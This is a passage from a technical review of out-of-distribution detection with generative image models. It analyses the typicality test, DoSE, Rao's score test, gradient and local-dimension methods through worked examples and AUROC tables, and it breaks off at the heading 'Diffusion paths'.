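Nalisnick and colleagues applied this score to batches and set the threshold by bootstrap. For some dataset pairs it gave the best results of any method, detecting 96% of NotMNIST batches of two under the FashionMNIST Glow and 87% of ImageNet batches of two under the CIFAR-10 Glow. Yet it detected no MNIST batches at any size, and only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 under the CIFAR-10 model. The MNIST result surprised the authors, who suggest that the annulus test loses useful information by leaving out the likelihood's stretching term. The 2018 findings support this explanation for SVHN, whose high likelihood came from that term.

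A second weakness is the radius the test assumes. The test centres its score on a sphere of radius √d, about 55.4 for CIFAR-sized images, but Choi and colleagues found that Glow maps CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images to shells with mean radii between 42 and 54. Ordinary images then lie well inside the sphere. A bootstrap threshold can widen the accepted band until it includes them, but the band widens on both sides and accepts more out-of-distribution inputs.

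Even with a perfect flow, very different vectors can have the same length. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) illustrates this with a five-dimensional Gaussian, where the test accepts any vector with a length near √5, including both (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0). In 3,072 dimensions, a vector with one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else would get a perfect score, although Gaussian noise practically never produces such a coordinate. The problem also occurs with real images. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) reports foreign images whose noise vectors fall inside the typical set.

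### When the averages match

The typicality test fails if out-of-distribution data have the same average log-likelihood as ordinary data. Under PixelCNN, the log-likelihood histograms for FashionMNIST and NotMNIST overlap almost perfectly, so the test rejects NotMNIST no more often than FashionMNIST at any of the three batch sizes. The images are still easy to tell apart, since MMD rejects every NotMNIST batch of ten under the same model. Changing the model can also remove the problem, as the typicality test rejects 99% of NotMNIST batches of two under the VAE.

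The test does worse when Glow is trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. The histograms for faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peak at nearly the same value. When Nalisnick and colleagues computed the gap over each whole test set, it was smaller for the CIFAR images than for held-out faces, so no threshold on the gap could reject the CIFAR images and accept the faces. PixelCNN and the VAE showed less overlap on these data, and Morningstar and colleagues later separated CelebA from CIFAR-10 by splitting the likelihood into its components.

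For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the test rejected only about 20% of batches, even at a batch size of 150. Nalisnick and colleagues write that this is unsurprising because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. But the two datasets have different classes. Even if CIFAR-10 were a subset of CIFAR-100, that would not explain the failure, because their theory concerns foreign data that lie inside the model's typical set. A simpler explanation is that both datasets consist of small photographs of everyday things, which Glow predicts about equally well.

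Out-of-distribution images can also be deliberately altered so that their likelihoods match those of in-distribution data. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) reports that, under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, doubling the contrast of SVHN images lowers their likelihoods until their histogram coincides with that of CIFAR-10. The test's success on the original SVHN images therefore depends on their low contrast, and a simple contrast adjustment makes it fail.

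Nalisnick and colleagues state the theoretical limit as a condition for consistency, meaning that the test detects a foreign source with certainty as the batch size goes to infinity. They claim that it does so unless the typical set of the foreign source lies inside that of the model. If r is the distribution of the foreign source, the gap converges to

| −E_r[log q(x)] − H(q) |

and the test can detect r in the limit only if this is above zero. The proof assumes that the limit is zero and concludes that the foreign typical set must then lie inside the model's, which would contradict the assumption that it does not.

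The condition on averages is accurate, whereas the subset condition misses some failures. For example, suppose the model is a standard Gaussian and the foreign source is a Gaussian with variance 1.5 in half of the coordinates and 0.5 in the other half. The average squared length is still d, so the gap converges to zero and the test never becomes reliable. But this source's typical set is not a subset of the model's, because it includes sequences of vectors that are zero in all the low-variance coordinates and have an average squared length of 1.5d, far outside the shell. A KS test could eventually detect this source, because the standard deviation of its log-likelihoods is about 12% larger than the model's.

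A batch from another source may pass the test because the test cannot detect that source or because the batch is too small. The test assumes that data are ordinary until there is enough evidence that they are not. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that a safety-critical system should start from the opposite assumption and require evidence that the data are ordinary. Getting that evidence would take examples from other sources.

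### One input at a time

With M = 1 the test reduces to the score

| log q(x) + Ĥ |

and flags an input if the score is above a threshold. This is now the usual form. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) classes it as point anomaly detection, which is harder than group anomaly detection on batches. *SCOPED* (2025) adopts the single-input definition of typicality for diffusion models and sets the permitted gap through a threshold calibrated on in-distribution data.

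A short calculation gives the price of testing in both directions. Let A be the AUROC of Bishop's one-sided rule, and suppose that ordinary and foreign log-likelihoods are normally distributed with the same spread. Write a for the value of −log q(x) − Ĥ at a random foreign input and b for its value at a random ordinary one. The one-sided rule orders the pair correctly if a − b is positive, which has probability A. The two-sided score orders it correctly if a² exceeds b², that is, if a − b and a + b have the same sign. When Ĥ equals the ordinary mean, these two quantities are independent and equally distributed, so each is positive with probability A. The two-sided AUROC is therefore

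A² + (1 − A)²

The two-sided score changes a one-sided AUROC of either 0.1 or 0.9 to 0.82. It therefore improves detection when the one-sided rule ranks inputs in the wrong order, but does somewhat worse when that rule was right.

Recent measurements follow this pattern. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a flow-matching model on two-second segments of electroencephalograms, which are scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They estimated Ĥ from validation data and used altered copies of the test recordings as foreign data. Filtering out all activity above 15 Hz made the recordings much more probable under the model. The one-sided rule then had an AUROC of 0.016, while the typicality score had 0.975, close to the formula's 0.97. Shuffling all the electrode channels made the recordings less probable, and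 the one-sided rule had an AUROC of 0.823, while the typicality score had 0.726, against a predicted 0.71. When an alteration barely changed the likelihoods, such as removing activity below 2 Hz, the typicality score performed at chance.

The formula implies that the score is never worse than chance, but it can be when the spreads are unequal. Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.421 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CelebA as the out-of-distribution data. The log-likelihoods of the CelebA faces overlap strongly with those of the CIFAR-10 photographs but are less spread out, so a random face is more likely than a random CIFAR-10 photograph to have a log-likelihood near the CIFAR-10 average.

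When the likelihoods of in-distribution data vary widely, the typicality score can make errors even on dataset pairs that it separates well overall. In their CIFAR-10 to SVHN experiment, the images with the highest and the lowest likelihoods both came from CIFAR-10. The score therefore rated some CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as more atypical than every SVHN house number. Computing Ĥ from validation data instead of the training images made a negligible difference.

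## Estimating the distribution of several statistics at once

A Glow model trained on faces gives CIFAR-10 images nearly the same log-likelihoods as faces, so a test on the log-likelihood alone separates them poorly. But a flow's log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, and CIFAR-10 images differ from faces in both. The density-of-states estimator (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2021, can use such differences. It estimates how ordinary data are distributed over several statistics of a trained model and flags inputs whose values are rare. Like the typicality test, it needs no class labels or examples of OOD data.

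### The procedure

The method works with any generative model that yields suitable statistics, including one that somebody else has already trained:

1. Train the model on in-distribution data, leaving out some examples for validation (10% in the experiments).
2. Compute the statistics for every training input.
3. Fit a density estimate to each statistic separately, or fit one boundary around all of them jointly.
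4. Score the training and validation inputs and compare the two sets of scores. A model that has memorized its training data will fail this check.
5. Decide how many validation inputs to sacrifice as false alarms and set the threshold to match. With 5,000 validation images and a target of 1%, the threshold lies just above the fiftieth-lowest score.
6. Compute the same statistics for each new input and flag it if its score is below the threshold.

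The density estimate in step 3 is a kernel density estimate (KDE), a smoothed histogram. It puts a small bump on each of the n training values and averages the bumps:

p_j(t) = (1/(n h_j)) Σ φ((t − T_j(x_i)) / h_j)

Here T_j(x_i) is the value of the j-th statistic for the i-th training input, φ is the standard normal density and the sum runs over i. The bandwidth h_j sets the width of the bumps. According to *Density Estimation*, a chapter in the user guide for the software library scikit-learn, a large bandwidth gives a smooth but biased estimate, and a small one gives a jagged estimate that varies from sample to sample.

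Morningstar and colleagues used the default bandwidth in SciPy, another software library. It equals the statistic's standard deviation times n^(−1/5), or about 0.12 standard deviations for 45,000 training images. With such narrow bumps, the estimate drops steeply outside the range of the training data. One standard deviation beyond the outermost training value, even the nearest bump has fallen from its peak by a factor of about e^36. A normal density falls by a factor of only e^4.5 between four and five standard deviations from its mean.

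The score of an input is the sum of the log densities over all statistics:

S(x) = Σ log p_j(T_j(x))

Adding the logarithms of the densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities, which gives the joint density if the statistics are independent. The paper's main text uses both forms, but a formula in the appendix adds the densities themselves, which is not equivalent.

The choice between adding densities and adding log densities matters when the statistics have different spreads. Take two normally distributed statistics with standard deviations of 1 and 100. Their densities peak at 0.399 and 0.004, so the largest possible sum is 0.403. An input at the mean of the first statistic and ten standard deviations from the mean of the second scores 0.399, almost the maximum. If log densities are added instead, the same input scores 50 below the maximum. Changing a statistic's units only adds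 a constant to its log density, so it doesn't affect the ranking of inputs by summed log density. The paper adds log densities in a later experiment, so the appendix formula probably omits the logarithms by mistake.

The alternative in step 3 is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around a set of points without seeing any from outside it. Each training input becomes a point whose coordinates are its statistics. Since some statistics vary far more than others, Morningstar and colleagues first whiten the points by rotating and rescaling the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The SVM then scores an input by a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on some of the training points. Each function depends on all the coordinates jointly, so this method does not assume that the statistics are independent. They used scikit-learn's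 default settings, under which the boundary leaves about half of the training data outside. Classifying inputs by this boundary would therefore raise far too many false alarms, so only the score is useful, with a threshold set using validation data.

### Statistics of a flow and of a VAE

Morningstar and colleagues tested the method with three statistics from Glow and five from VAEs. In the table, q(z|x) is the distribution over hidden vectors that a VAE's encoder returns for input x, and the prior is the distribution over hidden vectors that the model assumes before seeing any input.

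| Model | Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Glow | log q(x) | Log-likelihood of the input |
| Glow | log q(z) | Log density of the noise vector |
| Glow | log of the Jacobian determinant | How much the flow stretches space around the input |
| VAE | Cross-entropy of q(z\|x) and the prior | How far the encoding lies from where the prior expects it |
| VAE | Entropy of q(z\|x) | How spread out the encoding is |
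| VAE | KL divergence of q(z\|x) from the prior | The cross-entropy minus the entropy, also called the rate |
| VAE | Expected log-likelihood under the decoder | How well the model reconstructs the input |
| VAE | Importance-weighted estimate of log q(x) | Approximate log-likelihood of the input |

Two inputs can have the same KL divergence even when its two parts differ. Suppose the hidden vector has one dimension and the prior is a standard normal distribution. An encoding with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 has a KL divergence of 1.81 from the prior, and so does one with mean 1.9 and standard deviation 1. The encoder places the first input precisely at the centre of the prior, but it places the second well off-centre and with a tenth of the precision. The entropies are −0.88 and 1.42, so a detector that also uses the entropy can tell the two inputs apart.

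Most of the VAE statistics are averages over hidden vectors, and these averages have no exact formula. Morningstar and colleagues approximate them with 16 random draws from the encoder's distribution. They derive the random seed from the input, so the same image always gets the same statistics. The last statistic estimates the log-likelihood by averaging q(x, z)/q(z|x) over the draws and taking the logarithm. On average, this gives a tighter lower bound than the usual one for VAEs. Their VAEs had only two hidden dimensions, with a mixture of 200 Gaussians as the prior. With more dimensions, the models reached higher likelihoods and DoSE did about as well, but the competing detectors did substantially worse.

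The first of the three Glow statistics is the sum of the other two, so it adds no information. The VAE statistics have a similar redundancy in the KL divergence. This is a problem for the SVM version, which whitens the statistics by dividing each direction by its spread. Plotted in three dimensions, the Glow statistics all lie on a plane, so their spread perpendicular to it is zero apart from rounding errors. An implementation has to drop that direction, or whitening will magnify the rounding errors to the size of the real statistics.

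Bomatter and Gouk computed the same three flow statistics in 2026 for their flow-matching model of brain recordings and fitted the KDEs to validation data. In that model, the stretching term is the integral of the velocity field's divergence, which measures how fast neighbouring points move apart. The method can also use other kinds of statistics, and Morningstar and colleagues mention an input's distance from the mean of the training data and a classifier's top class probability.

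### When two shifts cancel

An input can have an ordinary log-likelihood that is the sum of two unusual terms. For example, suppose that among ordinary images log q(z) has mean −4,400, log|J| has mean 14,000, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100. If they are independent, their sum has mean 9,600 and standard deviation 141.

| | Ordinary mean | Foreign image | Distance in standard deviations |
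|---|---|---|---|
| log q(z) | −4,400 | −4,700 | −3 |
| log of the Jacobian determinant | 14,000 | 14,300 | +3 |
| log q(x) | 9,600 | 9,600 | 0 |

The foreign image's log-likelihood is exactly average, so Bishop's rule would rank it in the middle of the ordinary images, and the typicality test would rate it as more normal than any of them. Yet each part is at a value that ordinary images rarely reach. The joint density of the two parts is e^(−9) times its maximum, and only about one in 8,100 ordinary images (a fraction e^(−9)) has a joint density that low or lower.

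In a plot of log|J| against log q(z), inputs with equal log-likelihoods lie on a straight line with slope −1. Bishop's rule accepts everything on one side of such a line. The typicality test accepts the strip between two of these lines, however extreme the individual values of log q(z) and log|J| are. DoSE can reject inputs that lie too far along the strip in either direction.

Morningstar and colleagues plotted real data in this way for a Glow model trained on CelebA, showing the faces, the CIFAR-10 images and, for each method, a boundary that excludes 10% of the faces. The CIFAR-10 images are shifted away from the faces, but mostly along the lines of equal log-likelihood. The AUROC was 0.634 for the typicality test, 0.861 for DoSE with KDEs and 0.949 for DoSE with an SVM. The plot shows that the model had already computed numbers that separate the two datasets. This contradicts, at least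 for Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues' view that the failure on this pair was due to a fundamental limitation of deep generative models.

The log-likelihood is the sum of the other two statistics, so one might leave it out. This would help in the example, where about 0.4% of ordinary images score as low as the foreign one if the KDE version includes the log-likelihood, compared with 0.012% if it doesn't. The third KDE counts deviations in the sum a second time, so more ordinary images get very low scores.

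The third KDE becomes valuable if the two parts are correlated. Suppose that their correlation among ordinary images is −0.9. The standard deviation of their sum, the log-likelihood, is then only 45. An image that is 150 above the mean on both parts is 1.5 standard deviations out on each, which is not unusual, but its log-likelihood is 6.7 standard deviations too high. The third KDE would flag this image, while the two separate KDEs would not. The image from the table is much less unusual under this correlation, because it deviates in the direction in which ordinary images vary most. About 0.9% of them have a joint density at least as low. Separate KDEs can't account for the correlation, which may be one reason why the SVM did better on the CelebA model.

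VAEs can have a similar problem. Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood*, point out that a foreign image may have familiar textures, which the decoder reconstructs well, but unfamiliar content, which gives it a hidden vector with low prior density. The VAE's likelihood estimate multiplies the reconstruction and prior terms, so a good reconstruction can offset a low prior density, and an unusually high prior density can offset a poor reconstruction. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, their histograms of the hidden vector's length and of the reconstruction error separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 more clearly than the histogram of the likelihood bound does.

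### A bound on false alarms

Morningstar and colleagues support the method with a theorem, the same false-alarm bound that applies to the typicality test. For a batch of s ordinary inputs and a detector that uses the density q, the gap from the true entropy is

Y = −(1/s) Σ log q(x_i) − H(p)

and the bound reads

P(|Y| ≥ ε) · ε² ≤ KL(p, q)² + Var[log q(x)]/s

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity is at least c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Applying this to Y² with c = ε² gives P(|Y| ≥ ε) · ε² ≤ E[Y²]. The mean of Y² equals the square of Y's mean plus Y's variance. Y's mean is the cross-entropy of p and q minus the entropy of p, which is KL(p, q). Its variance is that of an average of s independent terms, which is Var[log q(x)]/s.

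For a perfect model of the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the KL divergence is zero and the variance of log q(x) is 1,536. With single inputs and ε = 100, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 1,536/10,000, or about 0.15. The true rate is close to 0.011, since 100 is about 2.6 standard deviations. At ε = 39, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Model error makes the bound uninformative at larger values of ε too, because it grows with the square of the KL divergence. At ε = 100, a divergence of 92 nats, only 0.04 bits per dimension for an image of this size, raises the bound to 1.

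Morningstar and colleagues use the theorem to explain why a model fitted by maximum likelihood may be a poor detector for single inputs. Such training minimizes the KL divergence but ignores the variance of log q(x), which has its full weight when s = 1. For the Gaussian, if the model's variance is 11% too large in every dimension, the KL divergence rises from 0 to about 8, but the variance of log q(x) falls from 1,536 to 1,247. The theorem's right-hand side drops to 1,312, so the wrong model has a better bound than the true one.

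That doesn't make it a better detector. A wider Gaussian has a flatter log density, so the test accepts a wider range of inputs at the same ε, and the accepted band of squared lengths widens from 400 to 444. This lowers the false-alarm rate, but the additional inputs can include OOD ones. The theorem contains no term for OOD data, so it cannot show that a change in q improves detection.

The theorem also does not match the detector exactly, because it takes q to be a density over inputs, whereas the KDE in DoSE is a density over values of a statistic. In the Gaussian example, the average of −log q(x) is about 4,359 for the density over inputs. For the density of the energy, which is spread over a few dozen units, the corresponding average is about 5. Using the second density in the formula for Y gives a mean of about −4,354, even though the model is perfect and the statistic is the one that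 defines typicality. The inequality P(|Y| ≥ ε) ≤ E[Y²]/ε² still holds, but the mean of Y is no longer a KL divergence and the bound is far above 1.

### Choosing the statistics

The theorem was meant to help with this choice. The true entropy H(p) is unknown, so Morningstar and colleagues expand the right-hand side for s = 1 and drop a constant, which leaves a quantity that one can compute from held-out data for any guess at H(p):

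average of (log q)² + 2 H(p) · average of log q

They suggest trying several guesses, such as the resubstitution estimate from the typicality test or any value between zero and the entropy of random pixels, which is 17,035 nats for a CIFAR-sized image. A good statistic should then give a low value. A statistic that is the same for every input is useless. A bandwidth of zero is ruled out because the resulting density is not smooth.

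In practice, several statistics got indistinguishable values, so the authors could not tell which was most informative. The mismatch between the two kinds of density may explain this. If H(p) is in the thousands and the average of −log q is 5 for one statistic and 9 for another, their squared differences from H(p) are within 0.2% of each other. The criterion also depends on units, because multiplying a statistic by 10 changes log q by 2.3.

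DoSE uses several statistics because its designers had no way to pick one. The paper's histograms suggest that this was wise. For a VAE trained on MNIST, the log-likelihood separates foreign images well. For a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the log-likelihoods of FashionMNIST and foreign images often overlap strongly, and the KL divergence from the prior is much more informative. A designer who used only the statistic that worked best on MNIST would have chosen badly for FashionMNIST, and would not have found out without foreign images to test on.

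Huang and colleagues object that DoSE's statistics are not guaranteed to contain enough information. They also warn against adding more statistics, because the density estimators in the second stage tend to work less well in higher dimensions. Their own method keeps the second stage but starts from sufficient statistics. A VAE's encoder and decoder each return the means and standard deviations of a Gaussian, and these numbers are sufficient because they determine the two distributions completely. However, a decoder returns a mean for every pixel, so the full set is far too large for a KDE or an SVM, and Huang and colleagues must condense it.

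They also prove a detection guarantee that holds even when the VAE estimates the likelihood badly. Unlike the bound on false alarms, this guarantee concerns foreign data. It depends on how far apart the two sources are in the input space, how well the decoder reconstructs ordinary data, how often the encoder confuses the two sources and how sharply the decoder's output can change. The first and third conditions involve the foreign source, so a designer can't verify them before foreign data arrive. The principle narrows the search for statistics, but whether those statistics expose a foreign source still depends on the source.

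The statistics don't have to involve the likelihood. *Likelihood-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection with Invertible Generative Models* (Ahmadian and Lindsten, 2021) fits a one-class SVM to the complexity of the image and a few features from the encoder of an invertible model. Avoiding the likelihood saves a lot of computation in models such as iResNet, where it requires an iterative approximation. Ahmadian and Lindsten report performance competitive with related methods.

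### Useless and misleading statistics

If designers can't tell in advance which statistics are informative, it matters how much the uninformative ones worsen detection. Morningstar and colleagues tested this with a VAE trained on FashionMNIST and with MNIST as the out-of-distribution data, a pair on which DoSE with KDEs had an AUROC of 0.998. They added the log densities of artificial statistics to the finished scores. A useless statistic was a random number t from the standard normal distribution, drawn the same way for both datasets. Its log density is −t²/2 plus a constant.

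Adding 10,000 useless statistics lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01, and adding 300,000 lowered it by 0.04, which still left DoSE ahead of the competing detectors on this pair.

The authors then simulated the worst case, in which every added statistic takes its most common value, t = 0, for each foreign image and varies as usual for ordinary ones. Now about 100 added statistics were enough to noticeably reduce performance with KDEs, and about 20 with the SVM. With roughly 300, DoSE performed worse than the alternatives.

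For an ordinary image, t²/2 has mean 1/2 and variance 1/2. Adding k useless statistics to the scores of an ordinary and a foreign image leaves the mean difference between the scores unchanged but adds noise with a standard deviation of √k. Adding k misleading statistics instead shifts the difference by k/2 on average in favour of the foreign image.

| Added statistics | Noise from useless ones | Shift from misleading ones |
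|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 300 | 17 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |

Noise of 100 units lowered AUROC by only 0.01, so the original scores of most clothing and digit images must have differed by well over 100 units. Such large differences are plausible for a KDE with narrow bumps, where a single statistic slightly outside the training range can lower the score by dozens of units, but they make this pair an easy test. If the scores of two datasets differ by only 2 units, four useless statistics are enough to add noise as large as that difference. On a pair such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where DoSE does little better than chance, the scores hardly differ even before noise is added. An experiment on one well-separated pair is therefore not enough to support the conclusion of Morningstar and colleagues that there may be no strong need to choose statistics carefully.

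At worst, multiplying the densities of the statistics reproduces the original problem with likelihoods. If the k statistics are independent and standard normal, the product is the density of a k-dimensional Gaussian, whose centre is highly atypical when k is large. For k = 100, the log density at the centre is about seven standard deviations above the average for ordinary inputs. DoSE flags only low values of the product, so it accepts an input whose statistics are all unusually close to their means.

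One could apply the density-of-states idea again, treating the score S(x) as a statistic and flagging unusually high values as well as unusually low ones. That would catch an input whose 100 statistics are all at the centre of their distributions. It would still miss a foreign image whose informative statistics lower the score by 50 while the misleading ones raise it by 50, because the two shifts cancel in the sum, as they do in the log-likelihood of a flow. The danger is small with the three or five statistics that DoSE uses, because even if all five were at their most common values, the score would be only about 2.5 units above the average.

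## Other statistics: gradients, latent noise, dimension and diffusion paths

DoSE works only if its statistics take rare values on OOD data. Researchers have also tried the gradient of the log-likelihood, the number of directions in which data can vary around an input, the path an image takes as a diffusion model turns it into noise, and the noise vector of a flow. Each has a theoretical argument for why OOD inputs should stand out, but most of these arguments have gaps, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

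### Rao's score test

Training stops near a point where no small change to the parameters raises the average log-likelihood of the training data, so the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters averages about zero over that data. An OOD input may still have a large gradient, because the model would have to change a lot to fit it.

The statistician C. R. Rao published a test of this kind in 1948. If g is the gradient, summed over a batch, the statistic is

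S = gᵀ F⁻¹ g

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of g gᵀ over inputs drawn from the model. The factor F⁻¹ keeps parameters that usually have large gradients from dominating the result. F has one row and one column for every parameter, which is far too many for a neural network. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, keep only the diagonal of F, estimate it from the training data, and combine Rao's test with the typicality test.

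They paired the typicality test with Rao's score test because each can detect data that the other misses. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions with an adjustable mean, and an OOD source produces the same vectors with all minus signs removed. The vectors keep their lengths, so the typicality test can't detect the change. But for a batch of two, Rao's statistic is proportional to the squared length of x₁ + x₂, which averages about 10,055 for the OOD source and 6,144 for the Gaussian, a difference of 25 standard deviations. Conversely, a vector of zeros is highly atypical, but Rao's statistic takes its lowest possible value there.

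The advantage of Rao's test in this example depends on having a batch. For a single input the statistic is the squared length of x, which rises as the log-likelihood falls, so the test is the same as Bishop's rule.

### Combining two p-values

The two statistics have different scales, so Bergamin and colleagues first convert each to a p-value, the share of validation inputs with a value at least as high. For ordinary inputs, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fisher's method, from 1925, then adds their logarithms:

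X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the tests are independent, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is

p = p₁p₂ (1 − ln(p₁p₂))

Suppose both tests return a p-value of 0.08, so neither rejects the input at the 5% level. The product is 0.0064, X² is 10.1 and the combined p-value is 0.039, so the combined test rejects it. The method can also weaken a strong result from one test. If one test returns 0.02 and the other 0.90, the combined p-value is 0.090.

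Fisher's combined p-value is wrong when the tests are dependent. In the extreme case where the second test duplicates the first, two p-values of 0.08 should combine to 0.08, but Fisher's method gives 0.039. A nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would then really be 9.3%, and a nominal 0.1% would be almost 1%. If low p-values on one test tend to occur with high ones on the other, the real rate is instead below the nominal one. AUROC does not reveal either problem because it depends only on the ranking of inputs. One remedy is to compute Fisher's statistic X² for validation inputs and set the threshold from those values, which already reflect any dependence. Another is to use the harmonic mean of the p-values, 2p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂), which leaves a duplicated 0.08 at 0.08.

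For a PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) trained on FashionMNIST, Bergamin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.014 between the two statistics, and X² followed the expected curve. With MNIST as the OOD data, another PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 0.831 with the typicality test, 0.882 with Rao's test and 0.937 with both. But for one Glow model, the typicality test scored 0.481, which is below chance, and combining the tests gave 0.860, lower than the 0.911 from Rao's test alone. Among five models trained on CIFAR-10, the combination beat both individual tests for three when SVHN was the OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, no combination exceeded 0.59.

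The results also vary between models that fit the data equally well. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, Rao's test had AUROCs of 0.794 and 0.689 on two checkpoints of the same Glow model that had the same test likelihood.

With p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can pick a threshold that keeps false alarms to at most a chosen share of all flagged inputs. It worked for FashionMNIST. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only five images at any target share below 20%, and all five were in-distribution.

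### Gradients layer by layer

Gradient sizes differ between network layers by orders of magnitude, so a few layers dominate the length of the whole gradient. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) therefore compute the squared length for each layer separately and fit a normal distribution to its logarithm on held-out data. The score is the sum of the log densities, as in DoSE, but with 1,353 statistics for their Glow model instead of DoSE's three.

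The full Fisher matrix for that model, which has about 44 million parameters, would take up 7,700 terabytes. Using the layer-wise lengths amounts to replacing each layer's part of the matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix. To support this approximation, the authors report that diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as off-diagonal entries in the layers they sampled. This is weak support for the approximation in a large layer. If a layer had 1,000 parameters and every off-diagonal entry were a fifth of the diagonal ones, with the same sign, the gradient's variance would be about 250 times as large in one direction as in any direction perpendicular to it.

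A stronger argument for gradients is that they do not depend on how one represents the data. Recording x² instead of x changes the log density by an amount that depends on the input but not on the parameters, so the gradient with respect to the parameters stays the same. Likelihoods, however, can change substantially. For 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, switching the colour format from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value changed the log-likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the photograph. This range is wider than the 1.075-bit gap between house numbers and photographs found in 2018.

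The table gives some AUROCs for Glow. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs. For single images, the gradient method beat the typicality test on 17 of 20 dataset pairs.

| Dataset pair | Typicality, single images | Gradients, single images | Typicality, batches of 5 | Gradients, batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.474 | 0.953 |
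| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.997 |
| GTSRB to SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 | 0.612 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet to CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.429 | 0.851 |

Batches help so much because the method sums the gradients before measuring their length. If a source's gradients have total variance v and a mean of length m, the squared length of the sum over B inputs averages Bv + B²m². For ordinary data, m is close to zero. If v = 1 for both sources and m² = 0.1 for the OOD source, the OOD value is 10% higher than the ordinary one for a single input and 50% higher for a batch of five.

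On diffusion models, neither method was consistently better. Dauncey and colleagues used only the likelihood bound's term for the last denoising step, because computing the full bound and its gradient takes about a minute per image. Both methods did badly with a VAE that generated poor images.

### Local dimension

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) estimate local intrinsic dimension to tell whether a high-density region is too small to hold much probability. The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of independent directions in which one can move from it and stay among plausible data. On a circle drawn in a plane, it is 1. Where data lie close to an n-dimensional surface, doubling the radius of a small ball around a point multiplies the probability inside it by about 2ⁿ, so probability grows more slowly with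 radius where the dimension is low.

Their illustration is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. Suppose, for example, that 99% of the draws come from a flat disc with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.001, and 1% from a thin needle with standard deviations of 0.001, 1 and 0.001. The density at the centre of the needle is still about ten times that at the centre of the disc. The needle has a local dimension of 1, and the disc has a local dimension of 2.

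Kamkari and colleagues propose that simple images, such as house numbers, lie on such needles in a model trained on photographs. This could also explain why the reversal disappears when one swaps the datasets. Photographs vary in many more directions than house numbers, so a model of house numbers that gave them high density would also give them a lot of probability and would generate them.

The method of estimating the dimension of the data surface depends on the model. For a flow, the estimate is the number of singular values above a cutoff in the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the noise vector. A singular value near zero corresponds to a change in the noise that hardly alters the image. For a diffusion model, the method adds a little noise to the image many times and records the direction in which the network would move each noisy copy. These directions point back towards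 the surface at right angles to it, so the dimension is the number of pixel values minus the number of independent directions. This requires more noisy copies than the image has pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10). In both cases, the cutoff is chosen so that the estimate matches a simpler one, based on nearest neighbours, on the training data.

The detector flags an input if its log-likelihood is below one threshold or its dimension is below another. The table shows the AUROC with and without the second threshold.

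| Dataset pair | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

These are best-case figures. With two thresholds, many settings produce the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues use the one that detects the most OOD images at each rate. Finding it requires OOD data. For SVHN to CIFAR-10, in the last row, the best setting switches off the dimension threshold, so the result is the same as with likelihood alone. A designer who has to divide a 5% false-alarm rate between the thresholds in advance would lose some accuracy on most pairs.

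The paper also reports that its dimension estimates for diffusion models differ greatly from those of established estimators. This does little harm to detection, which needs only the ranking of the estimates. A greater limitation is that the rule checks only for low dimension, so it misses OOD inputs that have an ordinary likelihood and an ordinary or high dimension.

### Diffusion paths

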